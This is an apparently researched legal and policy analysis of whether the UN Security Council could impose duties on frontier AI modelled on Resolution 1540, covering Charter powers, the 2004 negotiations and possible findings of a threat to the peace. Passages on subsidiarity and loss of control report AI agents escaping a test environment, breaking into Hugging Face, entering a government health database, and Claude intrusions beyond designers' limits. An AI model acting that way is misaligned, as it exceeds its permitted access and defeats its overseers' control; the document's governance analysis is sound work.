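# Prospects for a Security Council resolution on frontier AI modelled on Resolution 1540

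## What Resolution 1540 requires and how it was agreed

On 28 April 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to prevent terrorists, traffickers and other non-state actors from obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Fifteen governments voted on the resolution, and it bound every member of the United Nations at once, whereas states ordinarily take on such duties individually by signing and ratifying a treaty. Five of the fifteen (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent members of the Council. The General Assembly, in which all member states have a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

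The question is whether the Council could impose duties concerning frontier AI in the same way. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. A resolution could target compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run these models, instead of the models themselves.

### How the Council binds states

The Security Council's powers come from several articles of the United Nations Charter. In Article 24, member states give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Chapter VII contains the Council's strongest powers. Before using them, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then recommend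 or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations, and Article 42 covers force. Under Article 103, a member's Charter duties prevail if they conflict with its duties under any other international agreement, so a government cannot use a trade treaty to justify ignoring a binding Council decision.

Under Article 27, every decision needs nine votes in favour. On matters of substance, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This phrase is the source of the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members defeat a resolution by voting against it.

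Read literally, the phrase would also let a permanent member block a resolution by abstaining. South Africa made this argument about Resolution 284 (1970), in which the Council asked for a legal opinion on South Africa's occupation of Namibia. It claimed the request was void because two permanent members had abstained. The International Court of Justice (1971) disagreed. Council members and presidents had long and consistently treated voluntary abstentions as no obstacle to adoption, and a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote". (In March 2004, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN* still stated that all five permanent members would have to approve the draft of Resolution 1540.) A resolution on AI would therefore need nine votes and no veto, but Washington, Moscow and Beijing could all abstain. In principle, nine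 elected members could adopt it while all five permanent members abstained.

Procedural motions also need nine votes to pass, but a permanent member cannot veto them, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018) explains. Adopting the agenda is a procedural matter, so no permanent member can veto a discussion. Sievers and Daws, in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, count 32 procedural votes at formal meetings, most of them on the agenda. In 2005 Russia and China objected to a meeting on Zimbabwe, but it went ahead with exactly nine votes. In January 2022 Russia tried to stop a meeting on its troop build-up at the Ukrainian border and lost by ten votes to two. A proposed discussion can still fail for lack of support, as in 2018, when a proposed briefing on Syria by the UN human rights chief won only eight votes.

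The Council's clearest way to bind every state is a resolution under Chapter VII, in which it finds a threat to the peace and then "decides" something. A resolution outside Chapter VII passes by the same vote and can also be binding, although most people assume that it only recommends. The International Court of Justice held in the Namibia opinion that Article 25 applies beyond Chapter VII, partly because the article is in a different chapter of the Charter, and partly because Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding, so Article 25 would be redundant if it covered only those. Whether a given resolution binds depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions that the Council invoked and the surrounding circumstances. A binding resolution applies even to states that voted against it and states that have no seat on the Council.

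A presidential statement ranks below both. All fifteen Council members must agree to it, so even an elected member without a veto can block one. It carries political weight but is not normally binding. In January 1992, the Council's heads of state and government issued a presidential statement on arms control and proliferation. Resolution 1540, which reaffirms that statement in its preamble, imposed binding duties twelve years later.

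### The duties, paragraph by paragraph

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) consists of a preamble and twelve operative paragraphs, the numbered paragraphs in which the Council decides, requests or urges something. The first line of the preamble meets the condition in Article 39 of the UN Charter by stating that the spread of nuclear, biological or chemical arms, or of systems to deliver them, "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". The Council described this threat in general terms, without naming a country or a particular crisis. The preamble ends with the words "Acting under Chapter VII", without citing a specific article of that chapter.

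Paragraph 1 contains the simplest duty and the only pure prohibition on states themselves. States must not support in any form non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of those things, in particular for terrorist purposes. The laws must also cover attempts and anyone who acts as an accomplice, assists or provides finance. The Council left states to draft the laws "in accordance with their national procedures".

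The longest and most expensive duties are in paragraph 3. A state must be able to account for sensitive items, secure them in production, use, storage and transport, and protect them physically. It must have border controls and policing that can detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering. It must maintain export controls that also cover goods passing through its territory, the financing and transport of shipments, and the identity of the final user, with criminal or civil penalties for violations. Unlike the two paragraphs before it, paragraph 3 opens by referring to preventing proliferation in general, without mentioning non-state actors. Spain's ambassador pointed out after the vote that the term "non-proliferation" covers both states and private actors. Pakistan's ambassador, citing the preamble, insisted on the narrower reading that only non-state actors are covered.

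Paragraph 4 sets up a committee of all fifteen Council members, for no longer than two years, to report on implementation. It also "calls upon" states to send the committee a first report within six months. Many descriptions of this provision use stronger wording. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a guide by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says states are obliged to report, whereas the American delegate told the Council that the resolution "asked" them to. France said the committee would take all its decisions unanimously, which allows any Council member to block them.

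Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution may be read as overriding or changing what parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention are entitled or obliged to do. The same protection covers the duties of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency. With this clause, the Council chose not to use the priority that Article 103 of the UN Charter would otherwise have given the resolution over those treaties wherever they conflicted.

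In the remaining paragraphs, the Council mostly urges states to act. They should draw up national control lists (6), help states that lack laws, experience or money (7), support the treaties to which they are parties and keep industry informed of its obligations (8), hold dialogue (9) and take "cooperative action" against trafficking (10). The Council also says it will monitor implementation and may take further decisions (11), and it keeps the matter on its agenda (12).

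Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, told the Council that only paragraphs 1 to 5 are binding, because only they begin with "decides". (Paragraph 12 does too, but it imposes no obligations on states.) This rule generally works, but in the Namibia case the International Court of Justice treated as binding a paragraph that opened with "Calls upon all States". A court interpreting paragraph 10 of Resolution 1540 would have to weigh the wording against the full context, including Akram's remark.

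The resolution's scope depends largely on three terms, which the UN Security Council defined in a footnote for the purposes of this resolution only. A non-state actor is an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that fall within the resolution's scope. Because the definition depends on authority rather than ownership, a private laboratory working under a valid government licence would seem to fall outside it, but the same laboratory would fall inside it if it sold a pathogen without authorisation. Means of delivery are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use", which excludes ordinary aircraft and commercial drones. Related materials are materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or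 their means of delivery, and that are covered by a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement or included on a national control list. The drafters therefore did not have to decide which chemicals or machine tools were dangerous, because other bodies had already compiled the lists.

### From a speech to a draft

President George W. Bush asked the Council for such a resolution in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made governments worry about terrorists using these weapons, and the existing treaties bound states, not private groups. The Swedish diplomat and international lawyer Christer Ahlström writes that Washington chose a resolution because it wanted to close this gap quickly, without the long and politically awkward process of amending the treaties. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a briefing from the London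 policy institute Chatham House, also contrasts the speed of a Council resolution with the slowness of treaty-making.

Early in 2004, the world learned of a smuggling network led by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the founder of Pakistan's nuclear bomb programme. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Approves Resolution to Curb Spread of Illicit Arms*, Khan had helped spread nuclear know-how to North Korea, Iran, Libya and perhaps others. The treaties handled this kind of proliferation badly. Pakistan, the country most embarrassed by the network, held an elected seat on the Council.

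According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, the United States took nearly three months to draft a first text, then spent another three months, from December 2003, negotiating with only the other four permanent members. The ten elected members did not receive a draft until 24 March 2004. The talks leaked, and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, called the process "officially closed but informally transparent". But the states with a veto had settled their differences by the time the elected members could propose amendments.

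China obtained the largest change. Early drafts called for "interdiction", the stopping and searching of vessels that carry suspect cargo. The United States already led a group of 14 countries that did this, the Proliferation Security Initiative, and China doubted that the practice was legal. The permanent members removed the word before 24 March, so the full Council played no part in dropping it. The draft instead urged states to take cooperative action against illicit trafficking, in line with national and international law, and that sentence became paragraph 10 of the final text almost unchanged.

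What China gave in return is harder to establish because the five met in private. The Los Angeles Times reported that negotiators gradually overcame a Chinese veto threat. In a press transcript in the Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004), a reporter asked the American ambassador, John Negroponte, whether he had traded the word for China's acceptance. He replied, "Well, look - any other questions?" Negroponte also maintained that nothing in the draft hindered the Initiative, and after the vote the American delegate read the resolution as a call to "stop, impede, intercept" shipments. China had removed a word that might have given boarding operations the Council's approval, but it had not stopped the operations themselves.

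### Five weeks with the elected members

The sponsors revised the text three times between 24 March and 28 April. Comparing the March draft with the final resolution shows which changes the elected members and states outside the Council obtained.

| Point | Draft of 24 March 2004 | Resolution of 28 April 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for non-state actors | "Calls upon" states to refrain | "Decides" that states shall refrain |
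| Domestic laws | No reference to national procedures | Each state follows its national procedures |
| Committee's term | At most six months | At most two years |
| First national reports | Within 90 days | Within six months |
| Existing treaties | All states should adopt and implement them | States parties should implement them |
| Clause protecting the treaties | Paragraph 11, near the end | Paragraph 5, among the binding duties |
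| Disarmament | No mention | Several mentions, all in the preamble |
| Reach in time | No wording | "Henceforth", in the preamble |

Pakistan had the most to lose, because it possessed nuclear weapons outside the NPT and feared both pressure to give them up and further demands over the Khan affair. In the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Akram lists what his government had obtained. The sponsors had made the references to treaties apply only to states already party to them. They had inserted "henceforth" so that the resolution would not apply to past conduct. They had also grouped the binding paragraphs together, which in his view made it clear that the other paragraphs imposed no obligations. He then said that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities, "much less inspections", and no sponsor challenged him at the meeting.

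Akram also found the committee's two-year limit reassuring, although the March draft had proposed only six months. Germany and Spain welcomed the two-year term because it gave the committee time to act. Later resolutions have extended the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Germany and many other states complained that the March draft ignored disarmament, which they considered the surest way to keep the weapons from terrorists. They got disarmament language into the preamble but not the operative part, and Germany's ambassador, Gunter Pleuger, said he would have preferred more. Algeria tried and failed to add a call for a treaty on the subject. Brazil saw no need to place the whole text under Chapter VII but voted for it.

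The argument over Chapter VII was about force. On 25 March a spokesman at the American mission told Arms Control Today that a government which did not comply might face the threat of sanctions or military action. A year after the invasion of Iraq, other delegations did not want to agree to that, and the sponsors spent April denying that the resolution implied it. Britain's deputy ambassador assured the open debate on 22 April that the resolution was "not about coercion or enforcement". After the vote, Pleuger stated for the record that any measure against a defaulting state would need a fresh decision of the whole Council. The next day an American official called the resolution "the toughest mandate" the United Nations can give. Both men could cite the text in support, because it sets no penalties for states but invokes Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose them.

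Reaching Critical Will lists 48 states that spoke in the open debate, most of them without a seat on the Council. Some disputed the Council's authority to make general law. A United Nations press release on the debate records Pakistan's dissent and its admission that it had recently dismantled a proliferation network involving its own nationals. American officials wanted a vote before the Council presidency passed from Germany to Pakistan in May. Pakistan held out until the last moment, but on 28 April all fifteen members voted for the draft, which had seven sponsors: France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not sponsor it.

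### Why all fifteen voted yes

The resolution was agreed mainly because it targeted terrorists and smugglers, who have no seat on the Council and no government that will defend them in public. A ban on arming them asked very little of the five permanent members, none of which had to give up a weapon or open a site to inspectors. Akram objected that the Council could hardly enforce the disarmament duties of five members who hold both nuclear weapons and vetoes. The British ambassador answered that the new obligations applied to all states, including the permanent members. That was true, but a state that already guarded its stockpiles and licensed its exports had little left to do. Pakistan itself claimed to have met most of the requirements before the vote.

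The older treaties helped nearly as much. The sponsors could present the resolution as filling gaps in a system that most states had already joined. Security Council members repeatedly spoke of gaps and vacuums when explaining their votes, and Algeria justified the Council's action as exceptional because no binding rules existed on this one point. The treaties also supplied the definitions, and paragraph 5 assured their parties that the terms they had agreed, including access to peaceful nuclear technology, still stood. Such access was important to China, whose ambassador used his short speech to defend the right of developing countries to share in technology with both civil and military uses.

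The resolution also asked states for effort without setting a standard, since it does not define "appropriate" or "effective". The American mission conceded in March 2004 that nobody had yet worked out how to judge whether a government was complying. A state could vote yes without knowing what it would have to change at home, because it would largely decide that for itself. This made agreement easier but caused problems later for the committee that had to read the reports.

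The Council also had a precedent in Resolution 1373, which used Chapter VII after the September 2001 attacks to impose general counter-terrorism duties on all states. Spain's ambassador described Resolution 1540 as a continuation of that effort and thought a weaker legal basis would have been hard to explain the second time.

None of this would have produced a resolution without a government determined to pass one. The United States wrote the first draft, dropped the interdiction clause to keep China's support, rewrote the treaty language for Pakistan and pursued the resolution for seven months. Russia described itself as one of the initiators, and Britain argued for the resolution to the wider UN membership. A resolution on frontier AI would need at least one permanent member willing to make a similar effort, and no veto from the others.

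## Whether the Council may legislate on frontier AI

No article of the UN Charter expressly gives the Security Council power to make general law. In 1995 the appeals judges of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that the United Nations has "no legislature, in the technical sense of the term" (quoted in Tsagourias 2011, *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter*). Yet several times since 2001 the Council has required all states to meet obligations that have no end date and are not tied to a single conflict. Lawyers call this Council legislation. An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would be another example, and its opponents could begin with the arguments that India, Pakistan and others made in 2004.

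### What makes a resolution legislation

Hou (2022), in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, draws on a 2005 article by the international lawyer Stefan Talmon to define international legislation as imposing duties that are binding, general and abstract. A general duty falls on every state. An abstract duty covers a kind of conduct wherever it occurs, whereas an ordinary sanctions resolution deals with one country or crisis. The jurist Georges Abi-Saab, quoted by Musmeci (2023) in *Taking Stock*, adds that the rules must bind "in the unlimited future".

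Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted on 28 September 2001, has all of these features. It requires states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' funds. It applies to terrorism in general, which the Council did not define, and it has no expiry date. Resolution 1540 has these features too. Its obligations are indefinite, although the Council must periodically renew its committee's mandate.

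The Council's earlier innovations do not meet the test. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, points out that in the 1990s the Council administered territories, drew borders, ruled on compensation and set up criminal tribunals, but always in connection with a particular conflict. Resolution 1422 (2002) is harder to classify because it applied to all UN operations, but only for twelve months. In it, at American insistence, the Council asked the International Criminal Court not to pursue peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court.

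### The objections of April 2004

In the open debate of 22 April 2004, India complained that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation". Indonesia and Iran argued that the Charter gave it no authority to act as a global legislature. Musmeci, who collects these statements, agrees with them on the law. He argues that Chapter VII empowers the Council to deal with specific situations, and that practical reasons for going further do not provide a legal basis for doing so. Some scholars add that the Council took over the General Assembly's job, because Article 13 of the Charter entrusts the Assembly with encouraging the development of international law.

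According to Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, the United States, Russia, France and China largely ignored the question of the Council's mandate, while Britain denied that Resolution 1540 was legislation and presented it as a cooperative way of strengthening the treaties. Scholars have given better answers. Article 41 lists examples of measures short of force, and nothing in its wording confines the Council to one situation at a time. Tsagourias observes that the General Assembly has no power to legislate in this sense, so the Council can hardly have taken that power from it. This does not answer India's complaint, however, since India wanted states to make such rules by treaty.

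In a letter to the Council's president on 27 April 2004, the day before the vote, India stated that it "cannot accept any obligations arising from treaties that India has not signed or ratified". A state can normally stay out of a treaty, and it can avoid being bound by a rule of customary law if it objects persistently while the rule is forming. Marschik argues that Council legislation removes both options and sets aside the legal equality of states. The usual reply is that every member consented in advance when it accepted Article 25. Hou cites Hisashi Owada, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who accepted this in theory but doubted that Article 25 amounts to specific consent on any particular matter. That doubt carries more weight the further a subject is from what governments had in mind when they joined, and frontier AI is far from anything they had in mind.

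A related complaint was that the Council had bypassed treaty-making. Nepal called the draft "tantamount to a treaty by its fiat", and Namibia said states should fill gaps in the law through negotiation. Resolution 1373 was an even clearer case. Boyle, Hartmann and Savaresi show in *The United Nations Security Council’s Legislative and Enforcement Powers and Climate Change* that the Council took many of the resolution's provisions from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which had been ratified by only four of the 22 states needed for it to enter into force. They also maintain that Resolution 1540 altered the duties of states already party to the weapons treaties, despite the clause in paragraph 5 that denies any such effect.

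Supporters answered that the danger was urgent and that existing law had gaps. Singapore would have preferred a treaty but warned that "time is not on our side". South Korea thought it "fitting and timely" for the Council to close the loopholes, given how long a negotiation among all states would take. The lawyer Eric Rosand later defended Resolutions 1373 and 1540 as an innovative but lawful use of the Council's powers, although Musmeci notes that his case for a legislative role was mostly pragmatic. Resolution 1373 did not stop states from joining the terrorist financing convention, which now has 188 parties, and Musmeci credits the resolution for that.

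This support was conditional. Switzerland accepted a legislative role for the Council only "in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need". The Philippines and Algeria also called the resolution exceptional. Musmeci therefore does not read the unanimous vote as acceptance of a general power to legislate. Sponsors of an AI resolution could cite 1540 as proof that the Council has legislated, but they would still have to show that AI warrants another exception.

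The last objection concerned the Council's membership. Fifteen governments were making law for more than 190, and Nepal said the "opaque and exclusive decision-making process" inspired little confidence among the rest. The American delegate replied after the vote that the sponsors had made major efforts to consult and listen, and Liechtenstein valued the open debate because it helped the Council act on behalf of all members, as the Charter intends. But consultation did not give the other states a vote. On AI the imbalance would be sharper, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both hold a veto. They could block any duty that hurt them while letting through duties that mainly burdened others.

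No court is likely to settle these arguments. Boyle and his co-authors find that international judges have tended to presume Council resolutions valid. In the Kadi litigation over terrorist sanctions, the EU's highest court reviewed only the European regulation that carried out the Security Council's decision. Even Wang, who rejects the idea of a legislative power, concludes that the resolutions remain binding. An AI company might therefore challenge a national law implementing a resolution, but it would be unlikely to overturn the resolution itself. Doubts about legality matter more when governments decide how seriously to take duties they never agreed to. Boyle and his co-authors partly blame such doubts for the patchy implementation of Resolution 1540.

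### Which authority should make the rules

Tsagourias thinks legal argument alone cannot stop the growth of the Council's powers, since there are no enforceable criteria and no compulsory procedure for resolving disputes about them. He instead proposes a test of subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where it can do the job better than a lower one. He finds it in Article 2(7) of the Charter, which keeps the United Nations out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The test covers who should legislate and how. Resolution 1540 does fairly well on the second point because it left states to write their own laws.

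Several governments made similar arguments when the Council met to discuss frontier AI on 23 September 2026. Russia's delegate said that states should decide on controls at the national level, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Greece wanted the Council to examine AI's effects on peace and security without displacing the bodies that write technical rules, according to FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table*. These arguments have considerable merit, because the governments that host the developers can inspect and prosecute them, and the Council has no engineers of its own.

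The argument for Council action is that one state's controls on AI may fail to protect another state. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) built by the American company OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government database of health statistics. Australia cannot license or inspect a laboratory in California. The principle of subsidiarity could therefore support a Council resolution requiring each state to supervise the developers on its territory. It would give much less support to a resolution in which the Council wrote the safety tests itself.

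### What states have accepted since

Ten years after Resolution 1540, the Council legislated again, on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. On 24 September 2014, with President Barack Obama in the chair, it unanimously adopted Resolution 2178. The resolution requires states to prosecute their nationals for travelling or trying to travel abroad to commit terrorist acts or train for them, and to prosecute those who fund the journeys. More than 100 states endorsed it. Resolution 2396 (2017), which requires states to collect data on air passengers, had 66 sponsors, and Resolution 2462 (2019) on terrorist financing had 69. Musmeci finds almost no criticism of the Council's authority in the meetings on these texts, though Egypt complained in 2017 about "new and costly obligations on all States".

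These resolutions help the case for an AI resolution in one respect. According to Musmeci, neither a treaty nor general international law regulated foreign fighters before 2014, so the Council was creating entirely new duties. The lack of a universal treaty on frontier AI would therefore not by itself rule out a resolution.

In another respect they are less useful. Musmeci treats the wide support as subsequent practice, meaning conduct that shows how the parties to a treaty understand it. The International Court of Justice used the Council's practice in much the same way when it held that an abstention is not a veto. On this reasoning, states have accepted that Article 41 permits general law, but Musmeci argues that they accepted this only for fighting terrorism, and cites the resistance to Resolution 1540 as evidence. He also suggests that few states protested because terrorism was left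 undefined, so governments could use the new duties against their domestic opponents. If so, we can infer little from their silence about whether they would let the Council regulate an industry.

Wang is even more doubtful. He argues that the experience of Resolution 1540 made the Council wary of legislating, that it has largely refrained from doing so over the past decade, and that changes in world politics would now prevent it from expanding the practice. The 2017 and 2019 resolutions fall within that decade, but both extend earlier work on terrorism rather than open a new field.

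### Whether an abstract danger can threaten the peace

Before using Chapter VII on AI, the Council would have to find a threat to the peace under Article 39. Boyle and his co-authors describe two schools of thought about this step. Under the first, the Council only has to declare that a threat exists, and the judgement is entirely its own. Under the second, the finding must meet objective criteria, such as actual fighting.

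The Council's practice fits the first school much better. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although the outbreak involved no hostile actor. In the 2004 debate Pakistan argued that the danger of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction was not "imminent" and so did not meet Article 39. No terrorist group possessed a nuclear weapon at the time, although the Aum Shinrikyo sect had killed people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. The Council made the finding anyway, and Pakistan voted for it. Talmon, as Musmeci quotes him, holds that the Council must be able to deal with "abstract as well as specific threats". He requires only a "genuine link" between the measures the Council orders and the maintenance of peace.

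The Council can find that an abstract and partly future danger is a threat to the peace under Article 39, but it does not have to. In 2020 it said only that the Covid-19 pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace and security, a weaker phrase that echoes the Charter's chapter on the peaceful settlement of disputes. An AI resolution could easily end up with similar wording, which would express concern without making the finding that Article 39 requires.

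France has gone furthest in arguing that frontier AI falls within the Council's purview. It used its Council presidency in September 2026 to call the meeting on the 23rd. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, summarises France's rationale, which is that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge that serves both peaceful and harmful ends) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

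The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, stressed a different ground in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited the Hugging Face attack and intrusions by Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, as evidence that models can act outside the limits their designers set. He called this a very real threat, serious enough for the Council to take up. Barrot was justifying a Council meeting, which requires no finding under Article 39. Imposing binding duties would require one, and his two grounds would support different findings.

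### AI-assisted weapons in the hands of non-state actors

The Council's strongest basis for legislating on frontier AI is the danger that terrorists will use it to make biological or chemical weapons. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the Council already found that the proliferation of these weapons threatens international peace and security, so it would not have to declare AI itself a threat. It could reaffirm that finding and add that advanced models may supply expertise that used to be hard to get. The subject is also close to counter-terrorism, the one field where Musmeci thinks states have accepted general law from the Council.

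Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Council this example on 23 September. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, he spoke of terrorists misusing AI to build biological weapons and said that risks this grave were a matter for the Council, not only for economy and technology ministries. His view has no legal force, but it would help sponsors who needed to show that the danger was more than speculation by diplomats.

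France's argument goes beyond this precedent. Resolution 1540 does not cover malicious software, so a finding about AI-assisted cyberattacks would need its own justification. Sponsors could try to link the finding to terrorism under Resolution 1373, but that would leave out criminals with no political aim, who may well carry out more of these attacks. A careful drafter would keep the cyber finding separate from the biological and chemical ones, so that opposition to it did not block them too.

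A government could still dispute Talmon's "genuine link". It could accept that bioterrorism threatens the peace but deny that a particular model gives a terrorist much help beyond what textbooks already offer. The sponsors would need evidence of that help, and the evidence would have to justify the breadth of the duties. A rule for models with proven biological capabilities would be easier to defend than one for every large model.

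### Loss of human control

A finding about loss of control would concern AI systems that act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, whether or not anyone means harm. The legal argument for such a finding is respectable but has no direct precedent. The Ebola finding shows that a threat to the peace does not require a hostile human. However, that epidemic was already killing people in identifiable countries, and the Council did not use it to impose permanent duties on every state. The AI incidents of 2026 were also real events, but they were computer intrusions, and the catastrophe that worries the experts has not happened.

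Those experts spoke to the Council in terms that fit Article 39 quite well. The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members that the dangers were "real and imminent". Pakistan had said in 2004 that imminence was missing. Days before Bengio spoke, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, the panel had concluded that the Hugging Face attack gave no assurance that people could reliably control such systems. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, drew the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty, saying that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand."

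Musmeci argues that general resolutions should be necessary and proportionate, follow broad consultation, respect human rights and leave states some discretion over how to comply. Necessity would be the hardest of these to show for a resolution on loss of control, because its sponsors would have to explain why the few governments that host frontier developers could not deal with the problem themselves. The cross-border intrusions are their best evidence, and a more damaging incident would strengthen their case considerably.

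The closest comparison is climate change, another global danger that comes largely from the lawful business of private companies. Boyle and his co-authors understand why people turn to the Council, since the climate treaty process has 197 parties and moves slowly, while a Council resolution could bind every UN member at once. They find few firm legal limits on such a resolution outside the Charter itself, and suggest that the main practical limit may be finding the votes. They also warn that if the Council pushes its legislative role too far, it will lose support and invite challenges to the validity of its decisions. In a General Assembly debate in 2015, several states cautioned against using Chapter VII for problems that do not threaten the peace.

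Loss of control over AI is in some ways an easier case for Council legislation than climate change. Warming is gradual, whereas an AI system could cause serious harm within hours, which is closer to the emergencies that Chapter VII was written for. Legislating on climate would also interfere with bargains that states struck in the Paris Agreement, while frontier AI has no universal treaty to override. But without a treaty to build on, the Council would have to settle the basic terms itself. When it legislated on terrorist financing, it could borrow from a finished convention, and when it adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, it could rely on existing lists of dangerous materials. Climate change also shows that a plausible legal argument can achieve little on its own. The Council has never imposed duties to cut emissions, and in 2021 Russia vetoed a much milder draft on climate and security.

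### Concentration of compute

The weakest candidate is a finding that peace is at risk because a few companies or countries control most of the world's AI computing power. The concern is still serious. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its vision on others. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, thought unequal access to AI was a greater danger than powerful AI itself.

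The Council has never treated that kind of inequality as a threat to the peace. Hou's list of legislative resolutions covers terrorism, non-proliferation, migrant smuggling and international criminal courts. The non-proliferation precedent weighs against such a finding, because in Resolution 1540 the Council identified the spread of dangerous weapons as the threat and left its permanent members' arsenals alone. A finding against concentration would identify the existing holders as the problem, including companies based in countries with a veto. Sharing computing power more widely as a remedy could also worsen the risk of misuse that the weapons finding is meant to address.

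A resolution could regulate compute without making this finding. The Council can order controls on things that are not themselves threats, as it did in Resolution 1540 with borders, shipping and finance. Sponsors who want large computing facilities to report their customers would therefore do better to rely on the danger of terrorists building weapons, though they would have to show that tracking large amounts of compute helps to prevent that.

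## Which frontier AI duties could be written in the form of Resolution 1540

A drafter could write several AI duties in the form of Resolution 1540, with the Council setting each duty and governments writing the laws. In *International law and advanced AI*, a survey for the Institute for Law & AI of possible binding rules, Baker (2024) notes that an international regime could check whether each state meets agreed oversight standards instead of judging individual models. The form works best where AI resembles the goods and services that states already control under the 2004 resolution, and worst where the Council would have to decide which models are dangerous.

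### What people have proposed

Hardly anyone has published a proposal for an AI instrument based on Resolution 1540. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, wants the Council to widen the resolution to explicitly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for implementing the change. Punzi does not say what a ministry or an AI company would then have to do.

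Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* offers two options. The Council could amend Resolution 1540 to add AI to its definitions, require national laws on AI-enabled weapons, make states report on private AI development that affects national security, and extend the 1540 Committee's mandate to digital technologies. Or it could adopt a new resolution on emerging technologies that would regulate software with both civil and military uses, require states to control access to cloud services for training AI, and set up international oversight of private developers. Nicolini considers amendment easier because states already understand the existing duties, but expects technologically advanced states to resist it.

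The clause on cloud services is the most useful part of this list. Much of the rest concerns military equipment such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that may have chosen its own targets in Libya in 2020. Nicolini deliberately leaves aside AI's contribution to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A resolution along these lines would therefore omit the threat the Council has already recognised, and it would cover weapons held by the states that have to vote for it.

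Punzi and Nicolini also disagree about what Resolution 1540 covers today. Punzi thinks an autonomous AI system designed to deliver a weapon of mass destruction counts as a "means of delivery". Nicolini replies that AI only improves a delivery system. The disagreement matters little for frontier AI, since general-purpose models are not specially designed to deliver such weapons.

Punzi and Nicolini are less convincing on dual-use technology. Punzi says it seems to fall outside the resolution, and Nicolini says AI cannot be one of the "related materials". But that term includes technology that could help to develop the weapons, if it is on a national control list. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the weights of certain closed models on its export control list, then announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever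 holds a copy can run the model.) If the listing had lasted, the US government could have argued that Resolution 1540 already applied to weights that could help someone design a weapon, though other governments would not have had to agree.

*Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (Cleobury, 2023) suggests a much milder use of the Council. States would declare that humans remain responsible for military decisions, and a resolution would endorse those declarations. This approach would put no duty on AI developers.

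The detailed drafting is in proposals for treaties:

- Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of computing power, and would have states negotiate an agency to enforce the ban.
- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "pause button" made up of chip registries, customer checks, export controls and limits built into the hardware.
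- *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the most complete text. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and make governments report runs above 10²² before they begin. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.) A new agency would have a fifteen-seat executive council, with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members but no veto.
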